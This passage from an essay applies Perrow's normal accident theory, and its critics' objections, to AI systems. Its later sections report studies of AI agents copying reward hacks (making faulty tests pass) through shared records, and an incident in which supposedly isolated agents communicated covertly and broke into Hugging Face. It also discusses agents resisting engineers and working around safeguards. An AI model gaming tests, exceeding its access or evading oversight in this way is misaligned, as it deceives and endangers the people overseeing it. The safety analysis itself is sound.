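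Leveson and her colleagues are less sure that Sagan's cases settle anything, because a reader can take his near misses as proof of luck or as proof that the defenses worked. The bear incident fits both readings. A wiring fault at one base and an animal at another combined in a way nobody had planned for, and somebody caught the mistake in time. Sagan's evidence about learning seems more useful than the near misses. If organizations routinely fail to learn from close calls, even in a program this dangerous, then the habits the Berkeley group admired are harder to keep up than its studies of aircraft carriers suggest.

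### Does the chart match the accident rates?

Leveson and her colleagues accept Perrow's basic point that complex systems are harder to analyze, test and manage in a crisis. But they argue that if his chart were right, complex and tightly coupled industries would have the highest accident rates, and they don't. Commercial flying is very safe. Mining, which is low on the chart, has always been dangerous, and so have oil refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing.

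Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Perrow's theory. His chart lists chemical plants separately from "most manufacturing" and puts them in the complex and tightly coupled cell, so their bad record is consistent with his theory. He said that accidents in mines would mostly be component failures, not that mines would be safe, and a falling roof can kill miners without any unexpected interaction between failures. He was predicting system accidents, and overall accident rates can't show how many of those an industry has.

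Aircraft are a harder case for Perrow's theory. He classed them as complex and tightly coupled, the dangerous combination, yet wrote that commercial air travel was "safer than being at home". He still expected the growth of air travel to bring a catastrophic crash every month, with most of the crashes preventable and some inherent in the system. Even if he was right that some crashes are inherent, flying shows that a complex and tightly coupled technology can be safe enough for most people to accept.

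Leveson and her colleagues also complain that Perrow gives each industry a single place on the chart, although engineers can choose how complex and tightly coupled to make a design. They say that spacecraft designers, for example, favor conservative, loosely coupled designs, while Perrow puts space missions in the opposite cell. They suspect that he generalized from American nuclear plants, which for historical reasons shared one basic design. Perrow had conceded some of this when he praised Canadian reactors. Each such concession narrows his argument from nuclear power as such to particular reactors.

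They also find his definitions vague. Engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, including coupling through timing, shared data and physical structure, and each requires different protection. In engineering, coupling also helps make interactions complex, so the chart's two axes are not independent.

They use the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, to argue that Perrow was wrong to define accidents in terms of failures. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. The legs and the software had both met their specifications. Perrow could answer that the design had failed, since he lists design among the things that can fail. He also allowed in 1981 that a normal accident might start from a single source. But making every part more reliable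 would not have saved the spacecraft.

Their last objection is to his claim that safeguards add complexity and so cause new accidents. They agree that redundancy can backfire. Challenger's booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first, which helped persuade managers that a cold-weather launch was safe, and then both seals failed. But redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and they consider it among the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them the wrong way round. None of these changes makes the system more complex, and some make it simpler.

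This is probably their most important criticism, because the argument for inevitability depends on safeguards adding complexity. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, since Leveson and her colleagues admit that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job at an acceptable cost, which is close to what Perrow said about redesign. That leaves a disagreement about cost, on which they have some evidence. In their model of NASA's plans to return people to the Moon, rushing development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent and made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget, because engineers had less work to redo.

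### Was Three Mile Island a management failure?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argues in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001) that Perrow's theory fits few accidents and does not fit even Three Mile Island, the accident it started from. He attributes that accident to management failures, especially failures to pass on information, which other researchers had already used to explain a wide range of disasters. Perrow wanted to take the blame off the operators, and Hopkins points out that blaming management does this equally well.

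Perrow's own work contains ample evidence for Hopkins's argument. Besides the unheeded warnings from Davis-Besse, Perrow reported in 1981 that Three Mile Island had taken three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service two weeks before the accident and left them out, in violation of federal regulations. The water purifying machines had already shut the plant down twice. The staff did not always keep their record of locked valves up to date. A National Academies volume likewise puts part of the blame on managers, saying that regulation had lulled them into neglecting their own responsibilities.

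Perrow answered in 1981 that the company was not "particularly derelict", because complex plants are normally in this state. Ammonia plants, a mature part of the chemical industry, averaged 10 or 11 shutdowns a year and a fire every 11 months. In *Accidents, Normal* he later conceded that people at all levels of the company "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents", but said an accident would eventually have happened even if they had.

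That may be true, but Three Mile Island can't be the evidence for it, because we can learn little about well-run plants from an accident at a badly run one. Perrow's main example would not count as a normal accident under the stricter definition he used in 2012, in which everyone tries very hard.

Hopkins's explanation also has a weakness, one that Perrow described in general terms. Investigators look for faults at the plant that had the accident, but nobody looks for the same faults at plants that didn't. If most plants have poor records and ignored memos, those faults can't fully explain why one plant melted down. Hopkins's case would be stronger with a comparison between Three Mile Island and similar plants that had no such accident.

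In another article, *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins complains more broadly that the theory covers a very small category of accidents, defines its terms badly and offers little help with policy. He also thinks that adding power and group interests to the theory, as Sagan did, replaces it instead of extending it. That seems fair. An organization can hide its mistakes or neglect its training whether or not its technology is complex, so Perrow's chart explains less about accidents if those faults are the main cause.

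### Tests at oil refineries

Frederick Wolf tried to provide the kind of test that Perrow's footnote called for. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that there had been very few tests since 1984 and set out a statistical one. Perrow welcomed an earlier study by Wolf and Eli Berniker, saying it had found an effective way to measure complexity and coupling in chemical plants and had supported the theory.

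In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American petroleum refineries from 1993 to 1997 and measured reliability by the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances. He found a statistically significant relationship between those releases and the resources available to a refinery (*p* = .01, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong about one time in a hundred). *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a study with the same sample size and period, reports the same relationship after controlling for complexity and coupling.

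Wolf treats resources as part of coupling, since a refinery with little money has little slack. He suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budgets as well as from the process itself. This usefully extends the theory but also moves it closer to Hopkins's position, because managers can change a budget much more easily than the chemistry of refining.

"Validated" is too strong a word for Wolf's result. He counted accidental releases, and a corroded pipe can cause one without any unforeseen interaction, so his figures don't separate system accidents from component failures. A refinery short of money could also have more releases simply because it puts off maintenance.

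## How has the theory been applied since, and does it fit AI?

The refineries Wolf studied are similar to the plants Perrow started from. Perrow and others have also applied the theory to a military operation, the financial system and the world's computers. In these cases trouble spreads through people, contracts and software instead of pipes, which makes them a better guide to AI than a reactor is.

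### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone, and the helicopters belonged to the same operation. The weather was clear, and the crew of an AWACS plane, a flying radar station, was controlling both flights.

Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, trace how the mistakes combined. The rules required fighters to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered, but commanders had exempted the helicopters without telling the fighter pilots. The helicopters were sending the wrong identification code because their pilots did not know the zone had its own. They were also on a different radio frequency from the F-15s. Even on the same frequency, the F-15s' anti-jamming radios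 would not have worked with the helicopters' older radios unless the fighter pilots switched modes. The lead pilot flew past the Black Hawks and mistook them for Russian-built helicopters that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks that did not appear in the pilots' training pictures. When asked to confirm the identification, the second pilot answered "tally two", which meant only that he could see two helicopters.

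In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", people's gradual departure from written procedures. For example, AWACS controllers had orders to hand aircraft over to a second controller at the edge of the zone, but they had stopped doing this for helicopters. Helicopters usually stayed near the border, so the handover probably seemed unnecessary. Skipping it did no harm until the day the helicopters flew deep into the zone.

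The hidden links in Perrow's theory run mostly through equipment. Snook adds links that run through separate groups' habits, which each made sense locally. Perrow admired Snook's book for connecting the individual, the group and the whole system.

Snook also calls the shootdown a normal accident, which is harder to accept. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking radar onto them, and had said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the shootdown. The lead F-15 pilot also failed to report the unidentified aircraft to the officer who had to approve an attack. The tight coupling came from the pilots' haste, not from the technology. As Leveson and colleagues point out, slow helicopters were hardly a threat to an F-15, so there was time for a second look.

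### The financial crisis

The 2008 crisis began with losses on American home loans and spread to banks around the world. In *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, Guillén and Suárez (2010) argue that it was a normal accident because American finance had become both more complex and more tightly coupled since the late 1990s. Banks pooled loans, sold claims on the pools, and then pooled those claims again, until many buyers did not understand the risks they held. The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 affected more than 700,000 parties to its contracts.

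Their account of coupling is especially useful because it quantifies slack. A bank's own capital absorbs its losses, and the more the bank borrows, the less capital it has relative to its assets. Lehman, Bear Stearns and Morgan Stanley each came to hold more than 30 dollars of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of little more than 3 percent in the value of those assets could wipe out the capital. At 10 to 1, it would take a fall of 10 percent. Many of the new products also had no open market, so a bank in trouble could not easily sell them.

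Guillén and Suárez would leave finance complex but loosen its coupling by limiting borrowing and creating a transparent market for the new products. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, want to reduce both complexity and coupling, but expect powerful interests to resist.

Perrow disagreed that the financial meltdown was a normal accident. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) blamed financial leaders who knew what risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and the public. Complexity and coupling, he wrote, "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive". In his 2012 essay, he added that the firms' own risk assessors, government agencies and investors such as Warren Buffett had given warnings for years.

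The two sides partly answer different questions. Perrow explains why banks took on so many bad loans, while Guillén and Suárez explain why the losses did so much damage. Perrow accepted in 2012 that tight coupling had let the failures cascade. He also regretted that Congress had ended the separation of commercial and investment banking in 1999, because it had worked as a kind of modularity. It can therefore make sense to loosen a system's coupling even when someone was to blame for the accident.

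### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In a 1999 postscript to his book, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), Perrow wrote that this problem "could be the quintessential Normal Accident". He thought nobody could fully anticipate the small failures or imagine how they would interact.

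Many failures occurred in cash machines, card systems, traffic lights and power plants, but they stayed separate. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow gave much of the credit to the huge repair effort, but he also concluded that the world was "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". He suggested that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, such as a plant or an airplane. The links between such systems may be more like a web, in which people find alternative routes that no engineer planned.

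This was a concession, but one event is not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. The repairs may have removed the failures that would have interacted. People also knew the date in advance and were watching for trouble.

An unexpected software fault is a harder test of the theory. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a faulty 2024 update to a popular security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. This was mainly a common-mode failure, since one bad update disabled all the machines, and the damage could be widespread even without tight coupling between systems.

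### What writers on AI took from Perrow

In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), Matthijs Maas named opacity, speed, competing objectives and racing between developers as sources of such accidents. Opacity and speed correspond roughly to Perrow's complexity and tight coupling. Racing puts pressure on management, and Perrow thought such pressure would multiply the small failures that can interact.

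In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Thomas Dietterich drew on Perrow's opponents instead and concluded that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high reliability organization. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combined the two traditions in a framework for judging an AI application by the properties of the system around it.

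Some recent works mention Perrow only in passing. *EAIR* (2026), on AI agents in companies, lists normal accidents among older ideas that anticipated some of its risk categories. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) credits him with the view that catastrophic failure is a "structural inevitability" in complex, tightly coupled systems. That overstates his position, because he thought accidents were inevitable but catastrophes rare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful, noting that anyone applying the theory to a particular AI deployment has to explain which interactions matter.

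Kroll and colleagues engage with the theory more fully, adopting Perrow's idea that parts which all work correctly can still produce a disaster together. But they argue that people knew about the hazards behind the famous disasters and did not act, so it is a misconception that those disasters came from inherently unforeseeable interactions. This puts them closer to Hopkins than to Perrow's 1984 book, though Perrow later said much the same about most of those disasters.

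One of their AI examples is a model that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending to measure how ill people were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Perrow would probably call this a component failure, because one bad design choice led directly to the harm.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes something very like a system accident, though it never mentions Perrow. Software companies keep engineers on call to repair services that break. Some people now propose that AI agents should respond first and call an engineer only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but warns that agents may misjudge an incident, make it worse with their repair and keep trying. The engineers would then arrive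 late, have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done since, and might even have to fight the agents for control.

Hochstein starts from Ashby's Law, a principle from the study of control systems. The more situations a controller has to handle, the more complex it must be, and the harder it is for people to understand when it goes wrong. This is close to Perrow's argument that safeguards add complexity. As with Perrow's safeguards, nobody yet knows whether such agents will prevent more serious failures than they cause.

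### Where AI systems would go on the chart

Perrow's traits apply to a whole arrangement, including the people in it, so the same AI model can belong in different cells. These placements are only an illustration:

| Arrangement | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot whose answers a person checks | Mostly linear, since a question leads to an answer, a check and a decision | Loose, since the person can wait, ask elsewhere or ignore the answer |
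| A training run with saved earlier versions | Complex, since data, code and training goals affect one another and developers rely on indirect measurements | Loose, since developers can stop and go back to a saved version |
| Many agents acting on live systems | Complex, since agents share tools and build on one another's work | Tight, if agents act faster than people can review and nobody can undo the results |

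On Perrow's chart, the chatbot sits near the assembly line, the training run near the university, and the agents near the nuclear plant. The chatbot's placement depends on the person actually checking its output. Kroll and colleagues warn that people who only supervise automation become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. If that happens, the check remains formally in place but provides little slack.

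### Faults that spread between agents

Having several agents do the same work makes the group safer only if they don't all go wrong together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They were told not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

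Vaid found that only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' work, in which an automatic check labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

A rough calculation shows that this could greatly weaken redundancy. If four agents each cheated 7 percent of the time, independently, all four would cheat about once in 42,000 attempts. If instead one agent cheated at that rate, and the other three each cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing its accepted work, all four would cheat about once in 17 attempts.

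In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. This looks like one of Perrow's unplanned interactions, because the sentence was harmless until it was combined with a faulty test.

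An AI reviewer, added as a safeguard, rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Cheating also spread without any labels. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, Vaid let every agent see the work of six neighbors. The share that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

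Other results suggest that people could contain the cheating. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating in the networks reached only 12 percent. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

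Using different models might also help. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could have copied a cheat. But 16,129 of the agents used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A company could not safely assume that a second model would avoid the first one's errors.

Ordinary mistakes can spread too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study of a pipeline in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticized the result. A flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

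*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "strong coupling" for agents that are too similar and trust one another too much. This is closer to common-mode failure than to Perrow's tight coupling, which means that a system has little time or slack. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) raises a related concern about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Applications built on the same model may share its faults even if they never communicate.

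### Rollback and unintended aims

Software can have more slack than a reactor, which keeps producing heat after it is shut down. People can often pause a program, test a copy safely, or return to an earlier version. This is a good reason not to place all AI systems in Perrow's dangerous category of complex, tightly coupled systems.

But rollback only restores what is inside the system. It cannot recover a leaked secret or, in many cases, a payment to a stranger. It also depends on somebody noticing the fault, and the saved version may already contain it. For agents on live systems, the degree of coupling therefore depends largely on what their owners let them do without waiting for approval.

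AI agents that pursue unintended aims are a bigger problem for the theory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Hochstein sees this less as a mistake than as pursuing a goal in a way a person would not have chosen.

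Part of the incident fits Perrow's theory well. Agents that were meant to be separate affected one another along a path that nobody had planned, much as oil leaked into the tanker's engine room. But in Perrow's accidents, failures defeat the safeguards by coincidence, whereas an agent pursuing a goal may keep trying until it finds a way past them. Risk estimates that assume random failures could therefore be far too low.

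Perrow included design among the things that can fail, so an AI agent's wrong aim could count as a design failure. If the agent's makers could foresee how that aim would lead to harm, the result would be a component failure accident. If the agent deliberately works around one safeguard after another, the problem is closer to sabotage, and the theory offers little help in stopping it.

### What Perrow's verdicts would ask of developers

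To choose among Perrow's three verdicts (abandon, restrict or tolerate), AI developers would have to estimate both the worst harm one accident could do, especially to bystanders, and what people would lose without the system.

Perrow would presumably tolerate a chatbot that drafts letters. Agents that control payments or electricity supplies would be candidates for restrictions such as narrow permissions, delays before irreversible actions, and barriers between groups of agents. *Accidents, Normal* also recommends making the owners of risky systems pay for accidents, which would give developers a reason to accept such limits.

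The case for abandoning a dangerous system depends on having a cheap replacement. Many tasks have one, since the same model can give advice while a person takes the action. This is slower, though, and companies often want agents for their speed. A developer that gives up a system while its rivals keep theirs may also lose ground to them, a problem Perrow's verdicts do not solve.

People who expect better design or organization to be enough would consider these restrictions premature. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in arguing that extra controls can reduce risk if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and check them against it. Like Leveson, they would rather design a hazard out than control it. But they admit that it is an open question how well Leveson's methods will work for AI, because developers often use examples instead of step-by-step rules to specify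 what an AI system should do.

Their best precedent is site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers decide in advance how much failure they will accept. If a service exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features, and an executive who overrules them must face a formal review. These services are complex and change constantly, yet they are very reliable, which is good evidence against the idea that such systems must be badly run.

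But the method depends on some failures being acceptable. A company can survive a few outages and learn from them, and it has commercial reasons to prevent more. Neither is necessarily true of an accident that mostly harms other people and would be unacceptable even once. Perrow recommended restricting or abandoning technologies that could cause such accidents.
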